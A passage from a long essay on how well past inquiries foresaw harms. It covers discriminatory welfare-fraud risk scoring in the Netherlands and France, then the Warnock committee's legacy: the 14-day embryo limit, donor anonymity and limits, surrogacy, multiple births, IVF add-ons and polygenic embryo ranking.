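Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates, and settle up later. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud, stopped their benefits and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. More than 1,600 children of affected parents went into care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), an account of a parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry called those in power blind to people, justice and rights. An earlier parliamentary report brought down the government in January 2021.

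Applicants could easily make mistakes on the form, and the computer system carried wrong data over from one year to the next. From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose applications for closer checks. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office also admitted singling out 11,000 people for extra checks because they had a second nationality. In 2020, the data protection authority found that the office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

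As in Australia, an insider had objected, in this case Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office. She wrote in a March 2017 memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. She later became the minister in charge of the recovery, and her name is on the progress report that the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2026) sent to parliament in February.

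The recovery has been almost as troubled as the scheme. Dutch News (2024) reported that 68,376 people had applied for compensation by the end of 2023. A quick first check had recognised 33,335 of them as victims, which entitled each to €30,000. In January 2025 a committee warned that full recovery could take 15 to 20 years, though the government still aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the people paid had not been victims, and that officials had warned ministers about this. NRC relied on seven sources and internal emails, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million. The quick check made the opposite error from the original scheme, but for a similar reason,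 since examining every file properly was slow and expensive.

### Scoring French families

Every month, France's national family benefits fund, the Cnaf, runs the personal data of more than 32 million people through a model that gives each claimant what critics call a score of suspicion. The fund uses the scores to decide whom to check, and does not accuse people automatically. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, under data protection law and the ban on discrimination. In its brief, La Quadrature du Net argues, among other things, that the model targets single-parent families, most of which are headed by women, and so discriminates by sex. Ten more groups joined the case on 20 January 2026, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme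 discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

The Cnaf defends the checks by their results, reporting 29.2 million checks and €508.8 million of detected fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before. But those totals cover every kind of check, so they do not show how much the scoring contributes or whether it is fair. The agency has also set up an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations, and in January 2026 it introduced a new model and published it. Its own advisers were less comfortable than the agency appeared in its press releases. Minutes of a Cnaf ethics working group from November 2025 record a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe. According to the minutes, the Council of Europe has urged governments to abandon the models since 2017, and a debate about choosing people at random for checks will be hard to avoid.

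The new model did not end the case, because the challenged decision dates from when the old one was in use. In late January 2026 La Quadrature du Net requested the version in use since 2018. It had received no answer when it filed its observations in February, with the request attached as an exhibit (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). The applicants expected a hearing in the spring and want the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, so that a ruling would apply across Europe. No judgment appears to have been published by early December 2026.

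France gave people a legal right to contest a computer's reasoning almost half a century ago, but its citizens are now in court partly to find out the reasoning behind the agency's scores. Repeated inspections triggered by a score are a burden even when every inspection ends well, although the agency's defenders rightly point out that the score only selects people for inspection and a human inspector decides the outcome.

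### What the committees did not foresee

Neither committee expected officials to keep a system running after lawyers had told them it was unlawful, or to mislead the body meant to check it. Both anticipated some bad faith: the HEW committee wanted penalties for any employee who punished a colleague for reporting unfair practices, and the French one wanted a regulator with its own experts. But both assumed that the authorities would correct a system once the facts about it were known. Australia had an ombudsman, a tribunal and in-house lawyers, yet its scheme ran for more than four years. The HEW committee's case for class actions holds up better, since class actions in both Australia and Michigan won people compensation on top of their refunds.

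The warnings of the 1970s anticipated discrimination by risk profile, but not the way learned profiles can cause it. The HEW committee warned of "statistical stereotyping", in which an organisation labels someone a risk because of the group he belongs to, and the French commission had a similar fear. The HEW remedy was to tell people about the label and let them contest it, though the committee doubted that a lone individual would get far. It did not foresee programs that work out the risk groups for themselves from the files of past investigations. Such a program can pick out single parents or foreigners without anyone deciding that it should. If inspectors then check those groups more often, they find more errors there, and the next version of the program rates the groups as even riskier. A claimant who contests his own score cannot reveal this bias, because it shows up only when someone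 compares the scores of thousands of people.

Profiling can discriminate without machine learning. In 2024 the Dutch government promised refunds to more than 10,000 students over discriminatory fraud checks that used a few fixed criteria. The danger was also visible well before machine learning was common. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1986), written for the US Congress, listed computer profiles of types of people among the techniques straining existing privacy rules.

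### Were the computers to blame?

Many people who have studied these schemes blame law and administration. The Dutch journalist Jesse Frederik argued in a 2021 book that a harsh law, which parliament wanted and the courts upheld, caused most of the harm to parents. The Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* supports part of this argument. When the tax office settled the accounts in 2008, it found that half of all applicants had received too much. By then it had already adopted an "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, under which a family could lose the whole benefit over one unmet condition, and applying that reading did not require an algorithm.

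Robodebt offers similar evidence. Before 2015, officers had sometimes calculated averages by hand, often with the claimant's agreement. A manual version of the scheme ran in 2015 using the same data. When the online system failed, DHS brought in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and the unlawful debts continued. Holmes put much of the blame on ministers who wanted savings and talked as if fraud were common, although the evidence before her was that it was minuscule.

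These arguments are right about where the bad rules came from, but they leave out scale. An officer who rings the employer about each of 20,000 files will often find that an average is wrong, and Robodebt could meet its savings target only if officers stopped making those calls. Automation's share of the blame also differs between the schemes. It was probably largest in Michigan, where the agency had removed people from the decision altogether, and smallest in the Netherlands, where the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families however they were selected, though perhaps not the same families. In 1973 the HEW committee had already attributed part of the harm it expected from computers to the aims of organisations, the habits of bureaucracies and public attitudes.

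## 1984: The Warnock committee and the limit on embryo research

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a treatment in which doctors fertilise a woman's eggs with sperm in the laboratory and place a resulting embryo in her womb. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978.

Her birth delighted many people, but it also meant that human embryos could exist outside the body, where scientists could experiment on them. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry, which reported in July 1984. IVF was still rare and most of the research it made possible had not begun, so the committee had more room for foresight than those on computerised records. Its instructions covered "recent and potential developments", so it was in effect asked to look ahead.

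The Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee. Its sixteen members included doctors, theologians and lay people, and the most senior scientist was Anne McLaren, a biologist. According to a minister's summary to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1984), the committee's main proposals included a statutory body to license and inspect the new fertility treatments and all research on human embryos. The committee also proposed that nobody should keep an embryo developing for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and that some procedures, such as placing a human embryo in the womb of another species, should be crimes. It made further recommendations on donors, surrogacy and clinics.

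### How the committee reasoned

The members agreed not to decide when human life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as science. They asked instead how much protection an embryo should have. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, reconstructed their discussions from government files opened in 2016. She describes the abortion dispute, which later ended the American committee of 1988, as perhaps their main obstacle. Not deciding when life begins helped them avoid that dispute.

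Most letters from the public were hostile. By November 1983 the staff had counted 8 letters in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy and 284 against experiments on embryos. Organisations were more evenly split. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, examined 97 of their submissions on embryo research and found 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 with no clear position. The Catholic bishops held that a new human being exists from conception. The Royal College of General Practitioners objected that an embryo cannot consent. Supporters mostly pointed to infertility and inherited disease, and many wanted a time limit.

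The majority of the committee concluded that an embryo deserves some legal protection, but not absolute protection. They did not simply follow the balance of submissions, only one of which, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, had clearly argued that an embryo's value grows as it develops. Hammond-Browning calls the committee's approach broadly utilitarian because it weighed the embryo's claims against the good that research might do. Seven of the sixteen members dissented. Some opposed all research on embryos, and others objected only to creating embryos for research.

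### Why fourteen days

The Medical Research Council's guidelines already used a 14-day limit, and the American Ethics Advisory Board had suggested one in 1979. Other proposals ranged from five or six days, when an embryo starts to implant in the womb, to 21 days.

The committee devoted its whole meeting on 9 November 1983 to embryo research. Its staff had warned that people usually based a limit on how long an embryo could survive in the laboratory, so a technical breakthrough could overturn the reasoning. A more durable limit would need to be based on some change in the embryo itself.

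McLaren probably supplied the biology, although her paper is missing from the files. A fertilised egg divides into a ball of cells, most of which form the placenta and membranes. Only a small disc becomes the fetus. At about two weeks a line called the primitive streak appears on the disc and marks where the body will form. Until then the embryo can split into identical twins, and some discs never form a streak. One could therefore argue that no individual existed before the streak appeared. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recalled that this argument persuaded most of the members.

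The primitive streak alone would have made a poor legal limit. In a 2008 interview with Franklin and a colleague, Warnock explained that another scientist could always propose a more important landmark, or claim that a particular embryo was a late developer. A limit in days is clearer. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". Under the eventual law, research must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first.

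People who thought an embryo was a human being from conception saw no moral significance in the fourteenth day. They also attacked the word "pre-embryo", which supporters used for the first two weeks, as a distinction invented to make research acceptable. Others found the limit too strict, and two Scottish medical bodies had proposed 21 days. Warnock had privately told the staff that she saw no objection to experiments at any stage, but she recognised that public feeling required a limit. Croft thought the justification "a bit tortuous", because development is gradual and the embryo never suddenly becomes special.

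Franklin replies that any such line is partly arbitrary, and that this is an advantage because a law has to be changeable to last. That is a good defence of the rule as a political settlement, but it is less reassuring to anyone who accepted research believing that the limit was a moral boundary.

### From report to Act

Parliament took six years to legislate, and at first it seemed likely to ban the research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill by the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped all experiments on IVF embryos, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists then organised, and in later debates they and their allies talked less about infertility and more about preventing inherited disease. Their religious opponents became divided. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 followed the committee's proposals closely.

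The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the world's first regulator of its kind. Since 1991, clinics have needed an HFEA licence for IVF, and scientists have needed one for each research project on human embryos. Keeping an embryo past the limit is a crime. Many other countries that allow embryo research have adopted the same limit.

The committee's staff had looked further ahead than Parliament did in the Act. Their paper for the November meeting listed five long-term possibilities: stem cell research, replacement organs grown in the laboratory, fertilisation between species, cloning, and the growth of a fetus outside the womb. Within 25 years the HFEA had licensed work on three of the five in some form, allowing scientists to take stem cells from embryos, make cloned embryos for research, and make embryos by putting human genetic material into animal eggs.

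Some witnesses feared that scientists would go on to select children for intelligence. In 2015 Hammond-Browning judged that this had not happened, and credited British regulation and the complexity of the genetics. She accepted that some people might see the fear as partly realised, since the HFEA had by then approved testing embryos for more than 300 inherited conditions. American companies have since begun selling rankings of embryos by predicted intelligence, so it is too early to call the fear a false alarm.

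### When the laboratories caught up

*The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) reports that for most of the rule's history, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than about seven days. In 2016, one team in Cambridge and another in New York reported keeping embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Embryos used to die before they reached the limit, but scientists now destroy them at 14 days because the law requires it.

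Calls for a longer limit followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments. It set no new limit and asked for public discussion in each country. In November 2024 the HFEA recommended that scientists be able to apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) reports that the HFEA's chief executive confirmed the law's reference to the primitive streak would then have to be changed or removed.

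On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. This would let researchers study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes, and how organs begin to form. Each project would have its own limit within that maximum, which the HFEA would approve and enforce as a licence condition. The council had consulted the public at length, including through a summit of more than 100 people chosen to be broadly representative of the population.

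The reasons for the new limits differ from those for the old one. McLaren and Warnock pointed to a change in the embryo, however tortuous their argument from it. Greely openly bases his proposal on what researchers need. Miscarried or aborted embryos from the first four or five weeks are very hard to obtain, so he would let researchers use laboratory embryos for that period. This is close to the reasoning the committee's staff warned against in 1983. The proposal also removes one of the original reassurances. The Maternity Alliance, a charity, supported the 14-day limit partly because the nervous system has not begun to develop by then, but it has by 30 days.

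British law has not changed. Only Parliament can move the limit, and it last amended the 1990 Act in 2008. The HFEA's chief executive picked out two government bills of interest in 2026, one on the health service and one on regulators in general, but neither reforms the Act (HFEA, 2026). In a Lords debate in June, Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked for a select committee on reform and raised the idea of letting ministers extend the limit by regulations, without a new Act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Bishop of Chelmsford urged more caution in the same debate (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026).

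### Embryos without fertilisation

Since the late 2010s biologists have found that human stem cells, grown together under the right conditions, can arrange themselves into structures that resemble an early embryo, without a fertilised egg. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported models that looked much like an embryo of about 14 days. Scientists hope to use these models to study miscarriage, infertility and the safety of medicines in pregnancy. They can make the models in large numbers, but rely on fertility patients to donate embryos.

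The Warnock committee had agreed at its first meeting that the embryonic stage ran from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week. That definition does not cover embryo models grown from stem cells, which are never fertilised. The 14-day limit cannot be applied to them either, because it is counted from fertilisation, and a scientist can begin a model at a stage that already resembles a week-old embryo. The committee's instructions were broad enough to include such models, so their omission was an oversight. It would have been hard to avoid in 1984, when nobody had yet grown human embryonic stem cells.

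Lawmakers had clearer warning of cloning, which makes an embryo by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. The committee's staff had listed it in 1983, but the 1990 Act still defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency ban on placing one in a woman. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, and in 2008 Parliament widened the definition.

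In a 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics described research on embryo models as outside the existing British rules. Scientists in Britain have had a voluntary code since 2024, published by the university network Cambridge Reproduction and the charity Progress Educational Trust. The council supports the code but doubts that it will be enough if, for example, models develop the capacity to feel pain. It wants Parliament to define models as distinct from embryos, ban implanting them in a human or animal for reproduction, and let regulators try out flexible rules on a small scale. It opposes treating models as embryos because a similar reading of the law in Australia has practically stopped research there.

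This solution depends on models remaining different from embryos. If scientists one day make a model that could develop into a baby, it will be hard to explain why the law protects one and not the other. Naomi Moris and colleagues have therefore tried to work out which features of a model matter morally, in a framework described by Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*

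### Did the limit work?

Admirers of the Warnock committee compare Britain favourably with other countries. In 2018 the political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, whom Franklin quotes, found that Britain had introduced disputed techniques without the uproar or deadlock seen in Germany and the United States. Franklin attributes this to a bargain in which the public accepted the research in return for strict limits and close supervision. The comparison cannot show how much the 14-day limit contributed, because Britain also had a specialist regulator and held a public consultation before each new step.

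Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, is more sceptical in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, published on the day of the 30-day proposal. She points out that the limit hardly restricted anyone when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists began asking for a longer one once they could reach it. She suggests that it may only ever have been a symbol of what the public would accept. She also thinks that in the early days of embryo research scientists exaggerated the cures it would bring, and that the public is now relying on similar promises.

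Her history is right, but a symbol can still have effects. MPs voted by more than three to one to ban the research in 1985 but allowed it five years later, and a clear limit made that easier. Scientists could accept the limit easily because it forbade nothing they could then do. Until 2016, technical limits are enough to explain why nobody experimented on older embryos, so the committee cannot take credit for preventing it. Since then the law has been the more likely reason, and laboratories have obeyed it for ten years. No published work shows a human embryo kept alive for anything close to 30 days, so a new limit at that point would also, at first, forbid something scientists cannot do.

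## Donors, surrogates and fertility clinics since 1984

The 14-day limit was one of more than sixty recommendations in the Warnock report. Many of the others dealt with treatment, such as what a child may learn about a sperm donor or whether one woman may carry a baby for another. Redhead, Barker and colleagues (2025), in *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families*, quote the committee's admission that it could react only to what it knew and "what we could realistically foresee". The committee pictured a married couple, a clinic in their own country and a donor the family would never meet.

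### Anonymous donors

Doctors had inseminated women with donated sperm for decades before IVF, mostly in secret. The committee recommended that the donor and the couple never learn each other's identity, and that the child, on reaching adulthood, be able to find out only the donor's ethnic origin and genetic health.

The reasons for anonymity were partly legal. In 1984 a donor could be liable for maintenance as the child's father, and the child counted as illegitimate. The committee agreed with the English Law Commission that the child should be legitimate, as the child of the mother and her husband. Hansard (1984) records this as one of the least disputed points, and Parliament changed the law in 1987. Anonymity also kept the donor out of the new family, much as adoption law had long kept out birth parents. Warnock believed at the time that fewer people would donate without it.

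The committee wrote that it was wrong to deceive children about their origins, but it assumed that even a child who knew the truth could never trace the donor. In the Lords debate of October 1984, though, Lord Winstanley, a doctor, called a person's right to know his or her genetic inheritance "a very important matter". Within weeks, Sweden passed a law giving children that right.

Britain took twenty years longer to end donor anonymity. Progress Educational Trust's *Warnock changes mind on donor anonymity* reports that by then Warnock had changed her mind and wanted children to be able to trace their donors for social as well as medical reasons. A court case in 2002 confirmed that donor-conceived people had an interest the law must respect, and since April 2005 British clinics have been barred from treating patients with newly donated sperm or eggs from anonymous donors. People conceived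 from later donations can ask for the donor's name at 18. The change was not retroactive, which left out about 30,000 people conceived between 1992 and 2006, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Little for donor-conceived people in the Nuffield Council's report*. The HFEA holds the names of their donors but may not disclose them unless a donor agrees.

Many of these people now bypass the HFEA by using consumer genetic tests, which can identify a donor through relatives who have taken one. Redhead and colleagues draw on sixty interviews with donors, donor-conceived adults and parents. Some had taken a test for fun and discovered that the man who raised them was not their genetic father. One woman first suspected that her mother had had an affair, and later had to stop working. Another learned that her husband had donated sperm before they met, and felt shut out by the children's resemblance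 to strangers. Others were delighted with the relatives they found, and some found nobody.

The advice on anonymity looks dated mainly because attitudes changed. By 2005 most people who worked on the question thought people were entitled to know their origins, but disagreeing with them was not a factual error. The accidental discoveries, however, are a harm. The committee warned against deceiving children, and no British law obliges parents to tell them how they were conceived, so its advice is an *unheeded warning*. The committee did not foresee that a donor's promised anonymity could fail. That is a *miss*, but a forgivable one, because Alec Jeffreys discovered DNA fingerprinting in September 1984, two months after the report came out.

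The committee also wanted counselling to be available to everyone involved, at any stage. In September 2024 the HFEA withdrew the funded counselling it had offered to people applying for information about donors and replaced it with online advice.

### Ten children per donor

The committee recommended that no donor should have more than ten children through treatment, because of the "remote possibility" that two of those children might unknowingly have a child together and the risk that one donor might pass on an inherited disease. Britain later changed the limit to ten families, with no cap on the number of children in each.

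The committee did not specify whether its limit of ten applied to Britain or worldwide, because hardly anyone shipped sperm abroad then. Commercial sperm banks now do so on a large scale, especially from Denmark. One Danish bank estimates that it has helped create more than 85,000 children, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. A donor who has reached the limit in one country can still supply families in another. British clinics have reportedly exported sperm after a donor reached ten families at home. Redhead and colleagues think this breaches the HFEA's directions, which forbid exports for uses that would be unlawful in Britain.

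EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), an investigation by European public broadcasters, traced a Danish man who began donating sperm in 2005 as a student. He was healthy and passed the medical checks, but up to a fifth of his sperm cells carried a mutation in TP53, a gene that protects against tumours. A child who inherits the mutation has it in every cell and is likely to develop cancer, often early in life. The European Sperm Bank supplied his sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries until 2023, and at least 197 children were born. Danish clinics accounted for 99 of them, half born to women who had travelled to Denmark. Belgian clinics accounted for 53 children in 38 families, although Belgian law allows only six families per donor. In May 2025, when researchers knew of only 67 of the children, ten had already had cancer, and some of the children have died.

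The bank has not disclosed the total, which DW, one of the broadcasters, thinks may be far higher. Some parents heard nothing for a long time after the European alert of November 2023. A woman in Paris, whose daughter was conceived in Belgium in 2011, was not called until June 2025 because her clinic had lost her file when it changed computer systems.

Better screening would probably not have helped. Progress Educational Trust's *Nearly 200 children born from sperm of donor with cancer-causing mutation* cites a specialist who explained that the mutation arose in the donor's testes, so a blood test could not find it. The European Sperm Bank blamed the breaches of national limits partly on poor reporting by clinics and on patients who cross borders. But banks also had a financial reason to sell each donor's sperm to many families. The European Sperm Bank listed ten portions of sperm reserved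 for a single family at a starting price of €39,000, compared with just over €6,000 for a donor with no limit.

If a fifth of the donor's sperm carried the mutation, about 39 of his 197 children would inherit it. Under a worldwide limit of ten children per donor, about two would have, but the remaining families would have used other donors, each with his own small chance of carrying an undetected mutation. ESHRE, the European society of fertility specialists, therefore argues in a position paper of July 2026 that limits reduce neither the risk for an individual recipient nor the total amount of inherited disease. That is correct on average, but a limit does cap the harm one donor can do and makes the affected children easier to find, which matters when early scans can save their lives.

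The same paper reports that the risk of accidental incest is very low but gives other reasons for a limit. People who discover dozens of half-siblings often feel overwhelmed or mass-produced, and a donor cannot respond properly to a hundred requests for contact. The society proposes a maximum of 50 families per donor across the EU, to be lowered later to 15 or fewer. The Donor Conception Network's *Why 50 families is still too many* (2026) argues that even the starting figure is too high.

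The committee's concern about inherited disease was an *unheeded warning*, since several countries adopted limits but did not apply them, and no country could apply one beyond its borders. The committee itself called incest among donor siblings a remote risk, so its concern there was not quite a *false alarm*. The international trade in sperm was a *miss*. The committee thought that countries might one day regulate fertility services together, but it had in mind shared expertise rather than a market.

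In September 2026 The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* reported a second Danish donor, from a different bank, whose sperm carried a genetic variant that probably weakens blood vessels and other organs. His sperm went to 24 countries and led to another 53 births in Belgium. Belgian inspectors have now identified 121 breaches of the six-family rule. In October the Danish regulator admitted that it had not carried out the on-site inspections that the law requires after serious incidents, such as the discovery of a genetic disease in a donor's child (B.T.'s *Styrelse erkender mangelfuld kontrol med sædbanker* (2026)). An EU regulation that takes effect in August 2027 will require banks to keep registers to check national limits, but it sets no limit across borders.

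### Surrogacy

A surrogate is a woman who carries a child for someone else. The committee opposed surrogacy more strongly than anything else patients were asking for. It wanted to make it a crime for agencies or health professionals to provide surrogacy services, but not for private individuals to make an arrangement. Lord Ennals, who supported the committee in the Lords, set out the case against surrogacy. If money changes hands, someone has sold a baby. The surrogate may suffer when she gives the child up, or may keep the child and leave the couple with nothing. The couple may reject a child born disabled.

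Two members, Wendy Greengross and David Davies, dissented. They thought surrogacy might be the only hope for some couples and wanted licensed, non-profit agencies to be allowed to arrange it under medical supervision. They argued that a ban would prevent anyone from learning how it worked. Their argument is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that can be reversed.

In January 1985 a British woman, Kim Cotton, gave birth to a baby for a couple from abroad, through an American agency that paid her £6,500. The press was outraged, and by July Parliament had passed the Surrogacy Arrangements Act, which banned commercial agencies and advertising. The Act did not ban non-profit organisations, so it was closer to the dissenters' position than to the majority's, though it did not include the licensing the dissenters had wanted. The 1990 Act made surrogacy agreements unenforceable and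 created the parental order, which lets a court transfer legal parenthood from the surrogate to the couple.

Warnock came to regret her position on surrogacy. In her nineties, she told two visiting specialists that she felt "rather ashamed of the stance" she had taken, and explained that the committee had been alarmed by American agencies operating in Britain and that she could not imagine handing over a baby she had carried (Progress Educational Trust). She had also read a draft of a 2015 report calling for reform, and according to Surrogacy UK (2026), she admitted that her understanding of surrogacy had changed.

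The feared harms have been uncommon in Britain. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Surrogacy law in the UK* describes a study of surrogates at one clinic who worked as nurses, teachers, lawyers and managers. Their household incomes ranged from under £29,900 to over £160,000, though most were below £70,000. This does not look like the exploitation of desperate women, but one clinic is a small sample, and a commercial market might have recruited poorer women. It is impossible to tell whether British law *averted* the harm or the committee raised a *false alarm*.

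Abroad, the warning was a *hit*. In 2023 Greek police arrested staff of a clinic in Crete on suspicion of trafficking women to serve as surrogates and egg donors. Other cases are less clear. In 2014 newspapers accused an Australian couple of abandoning a twin with Down's syndrome, who was living with his surrogate mother in Thailand. Ennals had feared exactly this, but an Australian court later found that the couple had not abandoned him. Thailand and India have both closed their surrogacy markets to foreigners, and agencies have moved to other countries.

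British couples who hire a surrogate abroad apply for a parental order when they come home. The court is supposed to check that the surrogate received no more than reasonable expenses, but it can approve larger payments and almost always does, because the child's welfare comes first. The ban on commercial agencies therefore protects women in Britain but not the women whom British couples pay abroad. The committee did not foresee this problem, which worried Warnock for the rest of her life.

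In 2023 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed a "new pathway" for surrogacy. Non-profit organisations under a regulator would screen the parties before conception, and the couple would normally become the legal parents at birth instead of waiting months for a court to grant a parental order. Arrangements made abroad would still need an order. The government of the day declined to legislate, and its successor has not introduced a bill either, although the number of parental orders has risen since records began (Progress Educational Trust's *Surrogacy in the UK*). Opponents have not changed their position. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Normalising surrogacy* argues that people cannot be the objects of a transaction, and that each legal concession makes an unjust practice seem normal, which is similar to the view of the committee's majority.

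### Twins and triplets

For many years the greatest medical risk of IVF was multiple pregnancy. Hansard (1984) records a success rate of 10 to 15 per cent for transferring a single embryo, cited in that year's Commons debate. Doctors improved the odds by transferring several embryos at once, often as many as they had.

Suppose, to simplify, that each embryo has a 15 per cent chance of implanting, whatever happens to the others. If a doctor transfers three, the chance of a pregnancy is about 39 per cent, and 16 per cent of those pregnancies are twins or triplets. If better laboratory methods double each embryo's chance to 30 per cent, the chance of a pregnancy rises to 66 per cent, but a third of the pregnancies are multiple. Transferring several embryos, which was fairly safe when IVF usually failed, therefore became dangerous as IVF improved.

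Multiple pregnancies mostly harm the babies, who are often born too early. According to the HFEA's *Multiple births in fertility treatment 2019*, twins are four times as likely as single babies to die during pregnancy, seven times as likely to die shortly after birth and six times as likely to have cerebral palsy. Their mothers are more likely to have high blood pressure, haemorrhage and late miscarriage.

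The minister who summarised the committee's main proposals for the Lords mentioned no limit on the number of embryos. Lord Winstanley raised the issue because he disliked a technique that could give a couple "six or seven children" at once. In 1990 legislators worried about triplets but rejected an amendment to regulate GIFT, a related treatment that puts eggs and sperm into the fallopian tube. They settled for a letter asking the doctors' professional body to tell its members of their concern (Hansard).

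An ethics task force of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) later compared countries by the average number of embryos their doctors transferred. Triplets made up 0.5 per cent of deliveries where the average was below about 2.2, and 6 per cent where it was above three. The chance of pregnancy stopped rising with four or more embryos, but the number of multiple births kept increasing.

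The HFEA's first code of practice, in 1991, let clinics transfer up to three embryos. In the early 2000s the HFEA cut the limit to two for women under 40 and kept it at three for older women. Some doctors resisted, including a London clinic director who told the BBC that the limits were only guidelines and that he would do what he thought fit (*HFEA code aims to bring an end to triplet births*). The lower limit reduced triplets but not twins, who still made up 40 per cent of British IVF babies in the mid-2000s (HFEA's *The best possible start to life*). An expert group led by Peter Braude then recommended transferring one embryo at a time in women under 35 and penalising clinics that had too many twins (Progress Educational Trust's *UK expert group recommends one embryo at a time*). From 2009 the HFEA set clinics a maximum share of multiple births, which it lowered in steps to 10 per cent.

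In the 1990s about 28 per cent of British IVF births were multiple. By 2019 the figure was 6 per cent, and triplets had become very rare. Patients were no less likely to have a baby, because clinics can freeze a second embryo and transfer it later if the first fails. The HFEA's *Joint statement on the NGA multiple pregnancy report*, issued with professional bodies in 2018, confirms that the birth rate did not fall.

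Judged by its proposals, the committee missed the most serious medical harm of the treatment it was appointed to consider. But its most important recommendation, a regulator that inspects every clinic, gave Britain the means to correct the omission, though the regulator took almost two decades to use them fully.

### Paid extras

The committee wanted the licensing body to keep up standards in private clinics as well as the National Health Service, and it proposed that nobody should sell eggs, sperm or embryos without a licence. Most IVF in Britain is now private, and the committee did not anticipate that clinics would sell "add-ons", which are optional tests, drugs and procedures on top of the basic treatment.

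One of the most popular add-on treatments at fertility clinics was the endometrial scratch, in which a doctor lightly injures the lining of the womb in the belief that an embryo will then implant more easily. Clinics had been charging for it for years by the time Sarah Lensen and colleagues published a trial of 1,364 women in 2019. The birth rate was 26.1 per cent both with and without the scratch.

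The HFEA rates the evidence for add-ons and has given hardly any of them its top mark for improving the chance of a baby. It can refuse to license an unsafe procedure, but it has no power over prices and little over procedures that are safe but useless. Patients cannot easily judge add-ons for themselves, since most go through IVF only a few times and are desperate for it to succeed. This harm is a *miss*. The committee designed its regulator to protect embryos and maintain clinical standards, at a time when consumer protection received little attention.

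### Ranking embryos

The newest extra is selecting children for intelligence, which some of the committee's witnesses feared. Single genes cause some diseases, but traits such as height and intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A company calculates an embryo's polygenic score by counting its copies of each variant (none, one or two), multiplying each count by the variant's estimated effect, and adding up the results. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

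Choosing embryos by genetic score brings limited gains because the embryos come from the same two parents, so they differ less genetically than unrelated people do. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 centimetres in height, or 2.5 IQ points, on average. Companies now advertise larger gains from better scores. Patients often have far fewer than ten embryos. Because one genetic variant can affect several traits, selecting for one trait may also increase an unwanted one.

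In 2005 the MPs who reviewed the 1990 Act thought that technical limits would make choosing desirable characteristics "not realistic", apart from a child's sex (Progress Educational Trust). They also wanted critics to demonstrate harm before the law restricted progress. The UK government disagreed, replying in *Human Reproductive Technologies and the Law* (2005) that some harms, such as those to future children, may be impossible to demonstrate in advance. The law that followed lets clinics test embryos only for serious conditions and chromosome faults, and the HFEA says they may not choose embryos by polygenic score.

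The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British patients have found a way round this. A clinic legally tests their embryos for chromosome faults. The patients then use data protection law to obtain the raw genetic data and send it to an American company that ranks the embryos. They can ask their clinic to transfer the embryo they prefer, and the clinic may not know why. The right to see one's own records, which the committees of the 1970s fought for, has therefore weakened a restriction that Parliament based on the 1984 report.

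The witnesses' warning is still hard to score. The practice they feared now exists, but few children have been born this way, and nobody can yet show that it has harmed them. In Britain the law has probably kept the numbers down, so for now the closest category is *averted harm*, though the law no longer stops patients who can afford an American company's fee.

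## 1997: The US task force on genetic testing

Predictive genetic testing looks for inherited variants that make a later illness more likely. One recent use is ranking embryos. In the mid-1990s, most people who took these tests were adults from families with a known disease, such as Huntington's, and a few laboratories had just begun to offer tests for inherited risks of breast and colon cancer.

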